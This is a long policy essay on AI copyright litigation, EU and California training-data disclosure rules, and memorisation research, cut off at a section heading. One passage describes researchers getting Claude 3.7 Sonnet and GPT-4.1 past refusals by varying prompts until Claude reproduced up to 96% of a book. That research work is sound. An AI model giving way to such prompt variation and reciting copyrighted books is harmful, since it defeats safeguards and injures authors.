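The American Action Forum warns that growing litigation could slow the progress of advanced models. *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States’s Greatest Hurdle* (Hwang and Levine, 2025) calls the lawsuits an existential threat to leading US developers. That fear was reasonable given the possible damages in 2025, but Anthropic's growth since then is strong evidence against it, at least for settlements of this size. Chhabria dismissed the idea that losing such cases would stop AI development. He expected companies that stood to earn billions from copyrighted books to find a way to pay for them.

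*Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) notes that the company's prospectus still lists copyright liability as a risk to investors. But people who want AI development to slow down for safety reasons should not expect much from copyright. The size of Anthropic's settlement depended on how many registered books were in its pirated files. A developer could train a far more dangerous model on purchased books and owe nothing. A developer that did have to pay might cut its safety team before its computing budget.

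EFF, the digital rights group that backed OpenAI in New York, expects companies to settle or buy licences rather than risk a trial, and thinks these private deals will entrench the richest and earliest developers. Reddit's licences with OpenAI, Google and others are some evidence for this. They are reportedly worth tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Mass Law Blog, which is more than the imaginary start-up has. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts. When it sued Anthropic in June 2025 for collecting them without a licence, it relied mainly on breach of its user agreement and other state-law claims. A small developer could therefore face claims for breach of contract even if it won on fair use.

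Ross Intelligence is an example of what a lawsuit can do to a small company. It used legal summaries owned by Thomson Reuters to train a research tool for lawyers. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and within a year Ross announced that it was shutting down because the case had left it unable to raise money. The first major ruling against Ross, which rejected its fair use defence, came in February 2025, more than four years later. Anthropic faced far larger claims but found investors without difficulty.

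Still, licences are a minor obstacle at the frontier compared with the cost of computing. Entrenchment matters more for universities, non-profits and small companies that publish their models' weights. Outside evaluators can examine those models as deeply as they like without asking for access, so safety research would suffer somewhat if copyright costs made them rarer.

Others worry most about China. Just Security's *AI Copyright Wars Threaten U.S. Technological Primacy* argues that strict enforcement would restrict US developers while Chinese developers used the same books freely. Hwang and Levine cite a paper in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek named Anna's Archive, a library that includes pirated books, as a source of training text. They add that China's rules on generative AI require respect for intellectual property but exempt models that are not available to the public.

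This shows that Chinese developers may have easier access to books, but not that such access decides who leads. The US developers in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had already taken the same kind of material. Hwang and Levine also assume that if the developers lose, they'll have to license everything in their training data, which the essay calls practically impossible. It appeared a week after Alsup's ruling but doesn't discuss it, and under that ruling developers can buy the books instead of licensing them. The China argument would be much stronger if an appeals court adopted Chhabria's view, or if a court ordered a leading US model off the market.

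The most worrying effect for outside oversight may be that developers disclose less. Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model, in February 2023, listed Books3 among the training data. The writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey* that July cited the paper in their complaint. Less than two weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described its training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The lawsuit was too recent to explain the change, although Meta's lawyers could probably foresee one. OpenAI had already refused to describe GPT-4's training data in March 2023, citing competition and safety. Independent scores of developers' openness fell in 2025, but they don't show how much of the drop came from fear of being sued rather than fear of being copied.

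Even so, companies have a fairly clear incentive to hide data, as Levendowski described. Alsup tried to discourage this by holding the gaps in the record against Anthropic, but a judge can do that only after someone sues.

### Is the model itself a copy?

The settlement concerned files on Anthropic's computers, which the company can destroy without changing Claude. But if a model's weights contain the books, the model itself could count as an infringing copy. US copyright law lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies and of the things used to make them, so a judge could order the destruction of such a model. Anyone who distributed its weights would also be distributing copies, and an evaluator who had downloaded them for testing might possess one.

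For the purposes of his ruling, Alsup accepted the authors' claim that Anthropic's models held "compressed" copies of their books. He still found fair use, because making the copies was part of a transformative process and they didn't reach the public. A US developer can therefore win on fair use even if the court treats its model as a copy. Two European rulings from November 2025 show how much this question can matter where there is no general fair use defence.

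In London, the picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It then argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the UK by making the model available there. On 4 November Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument. She accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but found that the model's weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about its watermark appearing in some generated images. In December the judge allowed Getty to take the question of infringing copies to the Court of Appeal.

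A week after the London ruling, the Munich Regional Court decided against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. GEMA had shown that simple prompts made ChatGPT return the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, largely unchanged. The judges thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They held that the model's weights contained a reproduction of the lyrics, even if the words existed there only as numbers. They also held that the EU's text and data mining exception did not apply, because it covers copying for analysis but not lasting storage of whole lyrics. OpenAI could appeal. The EU's highest court has taken up related questions in *Like Company v. Google*, a case referred from Hungary.

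The two decisions rest on different evidence as well as different laws. Getty did not claim that the weights held its photographs, while GEMA could show the judges the model reproducing its lyrics. Courts will probably see more cases like GEMA's, in which the result depends on how much of the work someone can recover from the model.

### Measuring what a model has memorised

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They cut books from Books3 into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, the words and word fragments a language model processes. They then gave a model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

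A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers could multiply the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens instead of running the model thousands of times. If those probabilities average 0.986 (as a geometric mean), the chance of reproducing the whole passage is 0.986 to the power of 50, or about 0.49. At an average of 0.9, the chance falls to about 0.005, or one in 200. A nearly even chance of reproducing 50 tokens exactly is therefore strong evidence that the model has memorised the passage.

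The first version of the study covered 13 models with public weights. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, could reproduce passages covering about 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book with at least even odds. The figure for a comparable first-generation LLaMA model was about 4%. But the researchers found that even the largest models had not memorised most of the books. By the same measure, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce well under 1% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta.

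These results don't help AI developers or authors much. They undercut developers' claim that models learn only general patterns, because some books are plainly in the weights. They also make it hard to treat all authors alike in one class action, because a model may contain nearly all of one book and almost nothing of another.

This kind of test shows only that the model can continue a passage when given the correct opening, so 42% does not mean that a user could read 42% of the book. In a later version of the paper, the researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to generate almost the entire *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word from little more than its opening line.

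The method requires the probabilities that a model assigns to each token. Anyone can get these from a model with public weights, but developers of closed models rarely share them in full, partly because the probabilities can reveal trade secrets. Copyright owners can therefore gather evidence more easily against developers who release their weights, which gives companies another reason to keep weights private.

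Books can also be extracted from some closed models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, asked four commercial systems to continue the opening of a book and then to keep going. They measured how much of the book each system reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. For the first *Harry Potter*, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 77% and Grok 3 returned 70% without any attempt to defeat their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 continued the text only after the researchers tried many altered versions of the prompt. Claude then produced as much as 96% of a book, while GPT-4.1 soon refused to continue and stopped at 4%.

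In *Bartz*, Alsup relied on an undisputed record that Anthropic's filters kept infringing text from reaching users. He added that the authors would have "a different case" if such text did reach users, and the settlement leaves them free to bring one. A near-perfect recitation of a book would prove that the text was in the training data, but not where Anthropic got it. It could have come from a pirated file, a scanned second-hand copy or a web page, and only Anthropic's own records would show which.

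## The EU's public summaries of training content

Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data by the time they release the model. A US court, by contrast, can make a developer open its records only after someone has sued. For months, the leading developers published nothing that met the EU requirement, and most of their summaries since then have been vague. Even a complete summary would give a safety evaluator little information about how the developer had filtered out dangerous but legal material.

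### Why the EU wants summaries

The rule comes from copyright law. A 2019 EU directive created an exception for text and data mining, which applies only if the copier has lawful access to the works and the rightsholder has not opted out. On the web, a rightsholder can opt out by adding an instruction to a site's robots.txt file for crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away. A publisher can do this in minutes, but it can't see whether its articles ended up in a developer's training data anyway.

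Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. Providers must use a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. Recital 107, which explains the duty in the Act's preamble, calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and that takes due account of trade secrets.

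The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. The notice lists five groups or interests that the summaries should serve, in this order: copyright owners, people whose personal data a developer may have used, companies that build products on the model, researchers, and fair competition. The Commission hopes that researchers will be able to evaluate a model's limitations and "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used" (paragraph 11). Outside scrutiny of risk is therefore one of the official aims, though a minor one.

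The duty applies to both open-weight and closed models and covers every stage of training, from pre-training to final fine-tuning. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), from the European think tank Open Future, warned that some developers might present new models as updates of old ones to use the later deadline. Open Future had drafted its own, stricter template with the Mozilla Foundation.

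### The template, field by field

| Field | What the developer must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three ranges for each type of data, such as text or images | Exact amounts, and the share from each source |
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link, and a general description of the others | Names of the smaller ones |
| Licensed data | Whether it has any, and of what type | Who licensed it |
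| Other private data | Names of datasets that are already publicly known; a general description of the rest | All other names |
| Scraped web pages | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and which products | How much it used |
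| Synthetic data | The name of any model on the market whose outputs it trained on, and some information about unreleased ones | How much it used |
| Other sources | A description, for example of books it scanned or answers it paid people to write | Titles |
| Opt-outs | How it identifies and respects them | Individual requests |
| Illegal content | A general description of how it removes such material | Details of the filters |

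The size ranges are broad. For text, they are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The upper limit of the middle range is ten thousand times the lower limit.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type the developer used. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text has to name only the datasets above 300 billion tokens. Books3, with its 196,640 pirated books, would come to about 20 billion tokens if the average book has 100,000. The developer could describe Books3 in general terms without giving the name that helped the authors in *Kadrey*.

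The list of domains looks more demanding. A developer that scraped 20 million domains would have to name two million of them, although smaller companies need to name only 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower. But Open Future points out that the instruction to rank domains "in a representative manner" across text, images and video is unclear. If a developer makes one combined list, sites with a lot of text could displace those that supplied images.

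Common Crawl, the public index of web pages, leaves a larger gap. It counts as a public dataset, so developers don't have to include its domains on the list. Readers can look them up only if the developer identifies which of the many editions it used.

### What the Commission gave up for trade secrets

The Commission explains these gaps in paragraphs 17 to 22 of the notice. It requires specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law. It otherwise protects confidential information about data sources and about how developers select data and train their models, so developers don't have to publish the exact mix of their data. They have to disclose little about licensed data because the rightsholders signed the licences and already know about it.

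This test makes sense for a novelist, who needs to know whether a developer used her book before she can enforce her rights in it. It works badly for a researcher, because the freedom of science that the notice refers to gives her no specific claim against a developer. She therefore can't easily show that she needs any particular detail.

The field on illegal content covers material such as child sexual abuse images, terrorist content and infringing copies. It expressly excludes the ways a developer selects data to change what its model can do. A scientific paper on how to grow a virus is legal, and a developer can complete every mandatory field without mentioning whether it filters out such dual-use material.

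The concession may not have been necessary. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that properly completed summaries would reveal no meaningful trade secrets, because the leading developers train on much the same public web. This is probably true of domain names, since site owners can often see a company's crawler in their server logs, and a rival that has already scraped most of the web would learn little from the list. The argument is less convincing for how developers mix and clean their data, which competitors could copy.

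If every developer's list of domains looks the same, evaluators can't use the lists to explain why one model provides more information about pathogens than another. The difference more likely comes from how developers filter and mix their training data, which is what they have the best reasons to keep secret.

### What only the AI Office can see

The AI Act also provides for disclosure in confidence. Under Article 53(1)(a), a developer must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must cover, among other things, where the data came from, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered it, how many data points there are, and how the developer looked for unsuitable sources. For models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, the developer must add its evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing.

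Article 78 requires the Commission, and therefore the AI Office, to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The Office may request only what it strictly needs, must secure the material against hackers and must delete it once it is no longer needed. Draft procedural rules would also protect companies from each other. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that a model developer would get access to the investigators' file only through outside advisers. This resembles the "attorneys' eyes only" rule in the New York litigation.

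Unlike the experts in New York, officials at the AI Office can act on a danger they find, for example by ordering a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, so confidentiality does less harm here. But it still prevents outside researchers from checking the officials' work. If the AI Office looked at a developer's filters and took no action, outsiders would not know whether the filters were good or the officials had missed something.

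### Who has published, and how well

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) conducted the first systematic study of the summaries, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. In January 2026 they searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. A wider search found four, all from smaller developers, and a similar document that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model.

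They divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives its name and whether it gives contact details. An evaluator scored each one 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplied the result by a weight for importance, and a colleague then verified the scores. The final transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while the usefulness score depends on how easily people can find and understand the document.

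Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered one question about its data by writing that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

These scores measure how well a developer has filled in the form, not how much it has revealed. Bria 3.2, an image model, scored 87% and 95% partly because it was trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. The researchers also gave marks for optional fields, so a developer can lose points without breaking the law. As outsiders, they could not check the answers against the training data.

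The number of summaries grew quickly as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published in the first week of August, found 39. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by early December, but the number of models without a summary had also risen, to 46. In August the lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published summaries too.

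The missing models include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, and Google made 14 of the 46. This count is preliminary, because one summary may cover several models with identical training content, and the lab can't always tell which ones a developer meant to include. The legal duty had not changed since August 2025, so the prospect of fines seems to have persuaded developers to publish something, but it has improved the quality of the summaries much less.

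| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| SpeakLeash, Bielik v3 11B | B+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
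| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The first four are small, open developers, and all of them were more transparent than the six large companies. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, conclude that if small teams can write a good summary, well-funded companies can too. That rebuts any complaint that the summaries are too expensive to produce. But small open developers also have less to lose from disclosure. They tend to rely on publicly available datasets, have fewer users whose data they could train on, and aren't fighting a dozen copyright suits.

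Google's November 2025 description of Gemini 3 Pro's training data gave almost no information. The model card, as quoted by Open Future, lists public datasets, data from crawlers, licensed data, user data, other data that Google acquires or generates, and synthetic data. These are nearly all of the categories in the Commission's template. Google has since published a summary, and the table shows its grades.

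### What three readers could learn about Claude

Anthropic's summaries for its Claude models are a useful test because the court record in *Bartz* already contains a good deal about the company's data. In its August review, the AI Accountability Lab praised Anthropic for publishing separate summaries for models of the same family, which often revealed important differences between them. The Lab also found that the summaries were hard to locate, listed no scraped domains and used vague phrases, such as "some data was collected up to" a certain date.

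A rightsholder can find out what kinds of data Anthropic used, and the template also requires an account of how the company handles opt-outs. But she can't find out whether Anthropic used her site. The lab found nothing in the summary to show whether reddit.com was a source, although Reddit has sued Anthropic over the alleged use of its content.

An author also could not learn from a summary whether their book was among the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned. Those books belong under "other sources", where a provider can describe the material without listing titles. A summary that omits LibGen would not confirm Anthropic's statement that it never used LibGen for its commercial models, because providers don't have to name collections below the 3% threshold.

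A data protection authority should be able to learn from the summary whether Anthropic trained the model on people's conversations with Claude, and whether it used data from its other products. If it did either, Anthropic must also describe the products. The summary doesn't have to include how many people's conversations Anthropic used or whether it removed their names first. But an authority can use the summary as a lead, since European data protection law lets it demand the missing details from the company.

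A summary gives a safety evaluator some help in planning her tests. She can use the latest date of data collection to judge which published test questions the model could have seen in training, although the date is less reliable if the summary qualifies it with a phrase like "some data". Knowing the languages in the training data can help her choose which languages to test the safeguards in. If Anthropic named another company's model as a source of synthetic data, she could check whether Claude had picked up that model's weaknesses.

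She would still have to guess how much of the data concerned pathogens or hacking, what the filters removed, and whether her own test questions were in the training set. Unlike the data protection authority, she has no legal power to demand this information.

### The first requests, and what companies replied

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, conduct its own evaluations of models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The maximum fine for a missing or inadequate summary is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic kept up its October 2026 rate of sales for a full year, 3% of its turnover would be about $2.4 billion, well above the *Bartz* settlement.

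The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports more than 30 recipients.

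Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed to Euractiv that the requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some also asked about external evaluation, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The copyright questions went especially to developers that had skipped voluntary talks with the Office or had published no summary, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web.

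The AI Office can use these requests to obtain facts that the summaries leave out, but it must keep the replies confidential. The Office also has a limited role in copyright. It checks whether a developer has filled in the template properly but does not look for particular works in the training data. A publisher who suspects that a summary is false would have to complain to the Office or go to court.

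Companies had said little publicly before enforcement began. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a Euractiv report from January 2026 in which Google and OpenAI said they were working on understanding the requirements, while Mistral did not respond. By then the template had been available for about six months, and at least four smaller developers had completed it. Open Future suspects that each large company was waiting for another to publish first. This is plausible, because the first company to name its sources would be an obvious one for rightsholders to sue.

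### Parliament asks for a list of every work

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI. The committee text behind it, the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), argues that developers should provide an itemised list of every copyrighted work they used. An intermediary such as the EU's intellectual property office could then notify the owners. If a developer was not fully transparent, courts would under certain conditions presume that it had used a work unless it proved otherwise.

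At present, a vague summary protects a developer from lawsuits, much as Levendowski described for the United States. The presumption would make vagueness a legal risk instead, because courts would assume the worst about anything the summary left out.

A full list of the copyrighted works used in training would also help safety evaluators more than any field in the current template. Copyright arises automatically and lasts for decades, so the list would include most of the modern scientific papers and technical manuals in the training data. An evaluator could search it for work on dangerous pathogens. The list would not show how often each paper appeared in training or what the model learned from it.

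The committee also asserts that information about which third-party content a developer used is not a trade secret under EU law. That is doubtful as a general rule. EU law can protect a collection of facts whose precise assembly is secret, even if each fact is public, and a list of everything that went into a leading model might well qualify. (California's training data law, which xAI has challenged in court, raises the same problem.)

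Parliament's resolution doesn't bind anyone, and only the Commission can propose the necessary legislation. The Commission had already rejected an itemised list in its 2025 notice, on the grounds that the AI Act requires only a "summary", so a duty to list every work would probably require amending the Act. The notice encouraged developers, but did not require them, to tell rightsholders on request whether they had scraped a particular domain.

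### *Like Company v. Google*

A case before the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, may decide how much legal use a rightsholder can make of such information. Like Company, which runs news and other websites in Hungary, sued Google there, alleging that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and that the Gemini chatbot had reproduced them for users in 2023 and 2024. In April 2025 the Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, the first on generative AI to reach it, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*.

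Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges independently, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. It does not bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he recommends that they decline to answer the two questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had used Like Company's articles to train Gemini. In addition, the special right that EU law gives press publishers covers online uses of their publications, and he does not regard training as one.

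He addresses training anyway, and says that it involves copying protected works but that the text and data mining exception generally permits this. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also applies the three-step test, which limits exceptions to copyright, and finds that training neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms their owners. This finding differs sharply from Judge Chhabria's market dilution theory. Szpunar warns, however, that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional.

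If the judges agree with him, most disputes over training in the EU will depend on the exception's two conditions. Anthropic's downloads from LibGen would presumably fail the requirement of lawful access. A publisher that had opted out would want to know which crawler visited its site, whether it respected robots.txt and when it visited. The date matters because an opt-out added in 2025 may not cover pages that a developer copied in 2023. The template has fields for all of this, so the summaries would become more valuable to rightsholders if developers filled in those fields. The opinion would not make developers reveal more about data that matters mainly for safety.

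Copyright is territorial, so a European author may have no claim under EU law over copying that took place in Texas. Szpunar examines this problem before he turns to the exception. The duty to publish a summary avoids the problem because it applies to every general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. US companies therefore have to describe copying that European courts may be unable to punish. The committee's text also calls for EU copyright rules themselves to apply wherever training takes place.

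Szpunar was more receptive to Like Company's complaint about the chatbot's answers. Gemini can search the web for recent articles while writing a reply, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. He thinks this may infringe the publisher's rights in some circumstances, particularly if the chatbot gets around a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. A chatbot that only reports the facts would not infringe. The provider would be liable if such copying was inherent in its business model, or if it failed to take credible measures to prevent it.

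This fits badly with the template, which does not require developers to provide information about material that a chatbot only looks up. They must therefore publish information about training, where Szpunar thinks the law usually favours them, but not about live retrieval, where publishers may have a better case.

Some oppose further wins for publishers in these cases. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could leave creators' consent and pay unsettled while pushing Europe towards a licensing economy, in which mostly non-European multinationals offer AI as a service. Small open developers, which have published the best summaries, would probably find licences hardest to afford.

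The publisher Like Company had difficulty with its training claim largely because it couldn't show that Google had used its articles. A list of scraped domains would help future publishers in that position, but in August the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had published one.

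## xAI v. Bonta: trade secrets as a defence against disclosure laws

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish summaries of their training data. Three days before it took effect, Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, arguing that the law would destroy its trade secrets. xAI has lost so far, largely because it never identified a particular secret that it would have to publish. But the case is now before an appeals court, and a broad ruling for xAI could also undermine laws that make developers publish safety information.

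### What developers have to publish

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use in California, or who substantially modifies one. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that it has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models. It covers free systems as well as paid ones, and it reaches back to those released since 1 January 2022. Systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence are exempt. Everyone else must post a summary on their own website that addresses twelve topics:

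1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serves the system's purpose
3. how many data points there are, with estimates allowed for datasets that keep changing
4. what kinds of data they are
5. whether intellectual property rights protect any of the data, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed it
7. whether it includes personal information
8. whether it includes aggregate information about consumers
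9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it
10. when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The law calls this a "high-level summary" but doesn't specify how much detail it must include, and California has no template like the EU's. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to sue under the state's general unfair competition law.

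The published statements are all fairly vague. OpenAI describes its systems together, groups their data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI also names only broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements as general, and OpenAI's as particularly so.

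More specific statements about training data could help with safety. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that information about sources can help outsiders assess the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants material that makes a model behave unsafely in certain circumstances. It can also help them judge whether a model has already seen the questions in a test. But a phrase like "public internet data" is too general for either purpose. An evaluator would need to know which sites and datasets the developer used, and disclosing that much detail might reveal a real trade secret.

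### xAI's three claims

The main claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The argument in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) has four steps:

1. xAI has trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning them. Rivals who knew these things could fill the gaps in their own data. xAI makes employees sign confidentiality agreements and gives them access only to the datasets they need.
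2. Trade secrets are property that the Fifth Amendment protects.
3. What makes a trade secret property is the right to keep others from knowing it, and publication ends that right for good.
4. California offers no compensation, so it can't enforce the law against xAI.

xAI would like the court to treat this as a "per se" taking, a category that normally covers cases such as the government seizing land. The court would then not have to weigh the public benefit. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won such a claim over trade secrets. As a fallback, xAI argues that AB 2013 is a regulatory taking, meaning a rule that interferes with property so severely that the government should pay for it.

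xAI's speech claim rests on the First Amendment right to stay silent, which extends to statements of fact. Because AB 2013 dictates what developers talk about, xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. xAI also accuses the state of favouring certain viewpoints, because the law exempts military systems and legislators hoped it would help expose bias. Sokhansanj finds the argument about exemptions weak and notes that the law does not require developers to report on bias.

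xAI adds that the law would fail even a gentler test, because consumers care about how a model performs and can't do much with a list of datasets. It says that reports from developers or outside certifiers who test the models would be more useful. That is probably true for most consumers. But the certifiers would themselves do better work if they knew what was in the training data, as Charnock and colleagues argue.

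xAI's third claim is that the law is too vague to give fair notice of what it requires. The law doesn't define "dataset", and its twelve topics are only a minimum. xAI says it can't tell whether a high-level summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI also asks in its complaint whether a developer may simply name "the Internet" as a source or must list places like the Library of Congress.

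xAI's vagueness claim undercuts its trade secret claim. If "the Internet" might be a sufficient answer, xAI can't be sure that the law requires it to reveal anything valuable. Around the time it sued, xAI posted a short statement as a precaution and told the court that the statement gave away no trade secrets, so its real complaint is about what California might demand next.

### Pesticides and cigarettes

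The Supreme Court set out the test for when the government has taken a trade secret in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given federal regulators data to register its pesticides for sale, and objected to a law that let the regulators disclose some of that data. The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. It looked at three factors: the economic harm to the owner, the character of the government's action, and whether the owner had a reasonable expectation of secrecy when it invested in the information.

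The outcome depended on whether Monsanto could reasonably expect confidentiality when it submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978 federal law expressly promised to keep such data confidential, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. There was no such promise before 1972. After 1978 companies knew that regulators could publish health and safety data, but submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell their products. Monsanto couldn't block the law even for the protected years, because it could seek compensation afterwards.

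*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) went further in protecting secrets. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in order of weight, and planned to publish the lists where this might benefit public health. A federal appeals court in Boston struck down the requirement. Applying the three factors from *Monsanto*, the lead opinion found that the lists would make valuable recipes much easier to copy, and that a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before destroying such secrets. It also refused to treat permission to sell cigarettes in Massachusetts as a fair exchange for the secrets. One judge would have called the law a per se taking.

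*Reilly* does not bind courts in California, which follow the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In August 2025 a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain their prices and lets the state publish their trade secrets when the public interest requires it. The majority reasoned that companies in such a heavily regulated industry could not reasonably expect secrecy. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to hear the drug companies' appeal and argues that pesticides and tobacco were heavily regulated too. That is fair, but Monsanto won only for the years when it had an explicit promise of confidentiality.

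### Is a dataset like a cigarette recipe?

xAI began developing its models in spring 2023. A California legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and the governor signed it that September. By the reasoning in *Monsanto*, xAI had notice of the law when it assembled any new data for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which came out in 2025. Its best case concerns the data behind Grok-1 and Grok-2, which it released before the signing.

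Even for those models, xAI can't point to a promise like the one Monsanto had. It relies on the general trade secret statutes, which prohibit misusing secrets but contain no guarantee that a legislature will never require disclosure. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused to find such a promise in a similarly general statute. However, the Ninth Circuit's reason for ruling against the drug companies applies poorly to xAI, because AI was hardly regulated in 2023. California has argued that xAI should have expected more regulatory scrutiny even though generative AI was new. Hattingh agrees that it would have been unreasonable to assume that no regulation would follow, but a general expectation of regulation gives weaker notice than decades of drug law.

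The economic harm depends on how much detail California requires. The closest equivalent to the Massachusetts ingredient lists would be a full list of xAI's datasets with the share each contributed, which a competitor could certainly use. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose shares. In Hattingh's example, a company that has invented a better way to filter data can disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. That is plausible for an archive that nobody else has thought of, but not for the categories in the statements published so far.

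xAI has a stronger argument than the drug companies did about the character of the law. Oregon officials must decide that publication serves the public interest before they reveal a secret, whereas AB 2013 has no such step and gives developers no way to mark information as confidential. Hattingh concedes that disclosure to regulators alone might satisfy some of the public interest. It might satisfy much of the public's interest in safety, since a regulator with the staff to check for poisoned data could learn more from a detailed confidential list than the public can from a vague summary.

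So the takings claim looks weak if California requires only the kind of statement that OpenAI and xAI have posted. It would become serious if the state required a list of individual sources.

### Judge Bernal's order

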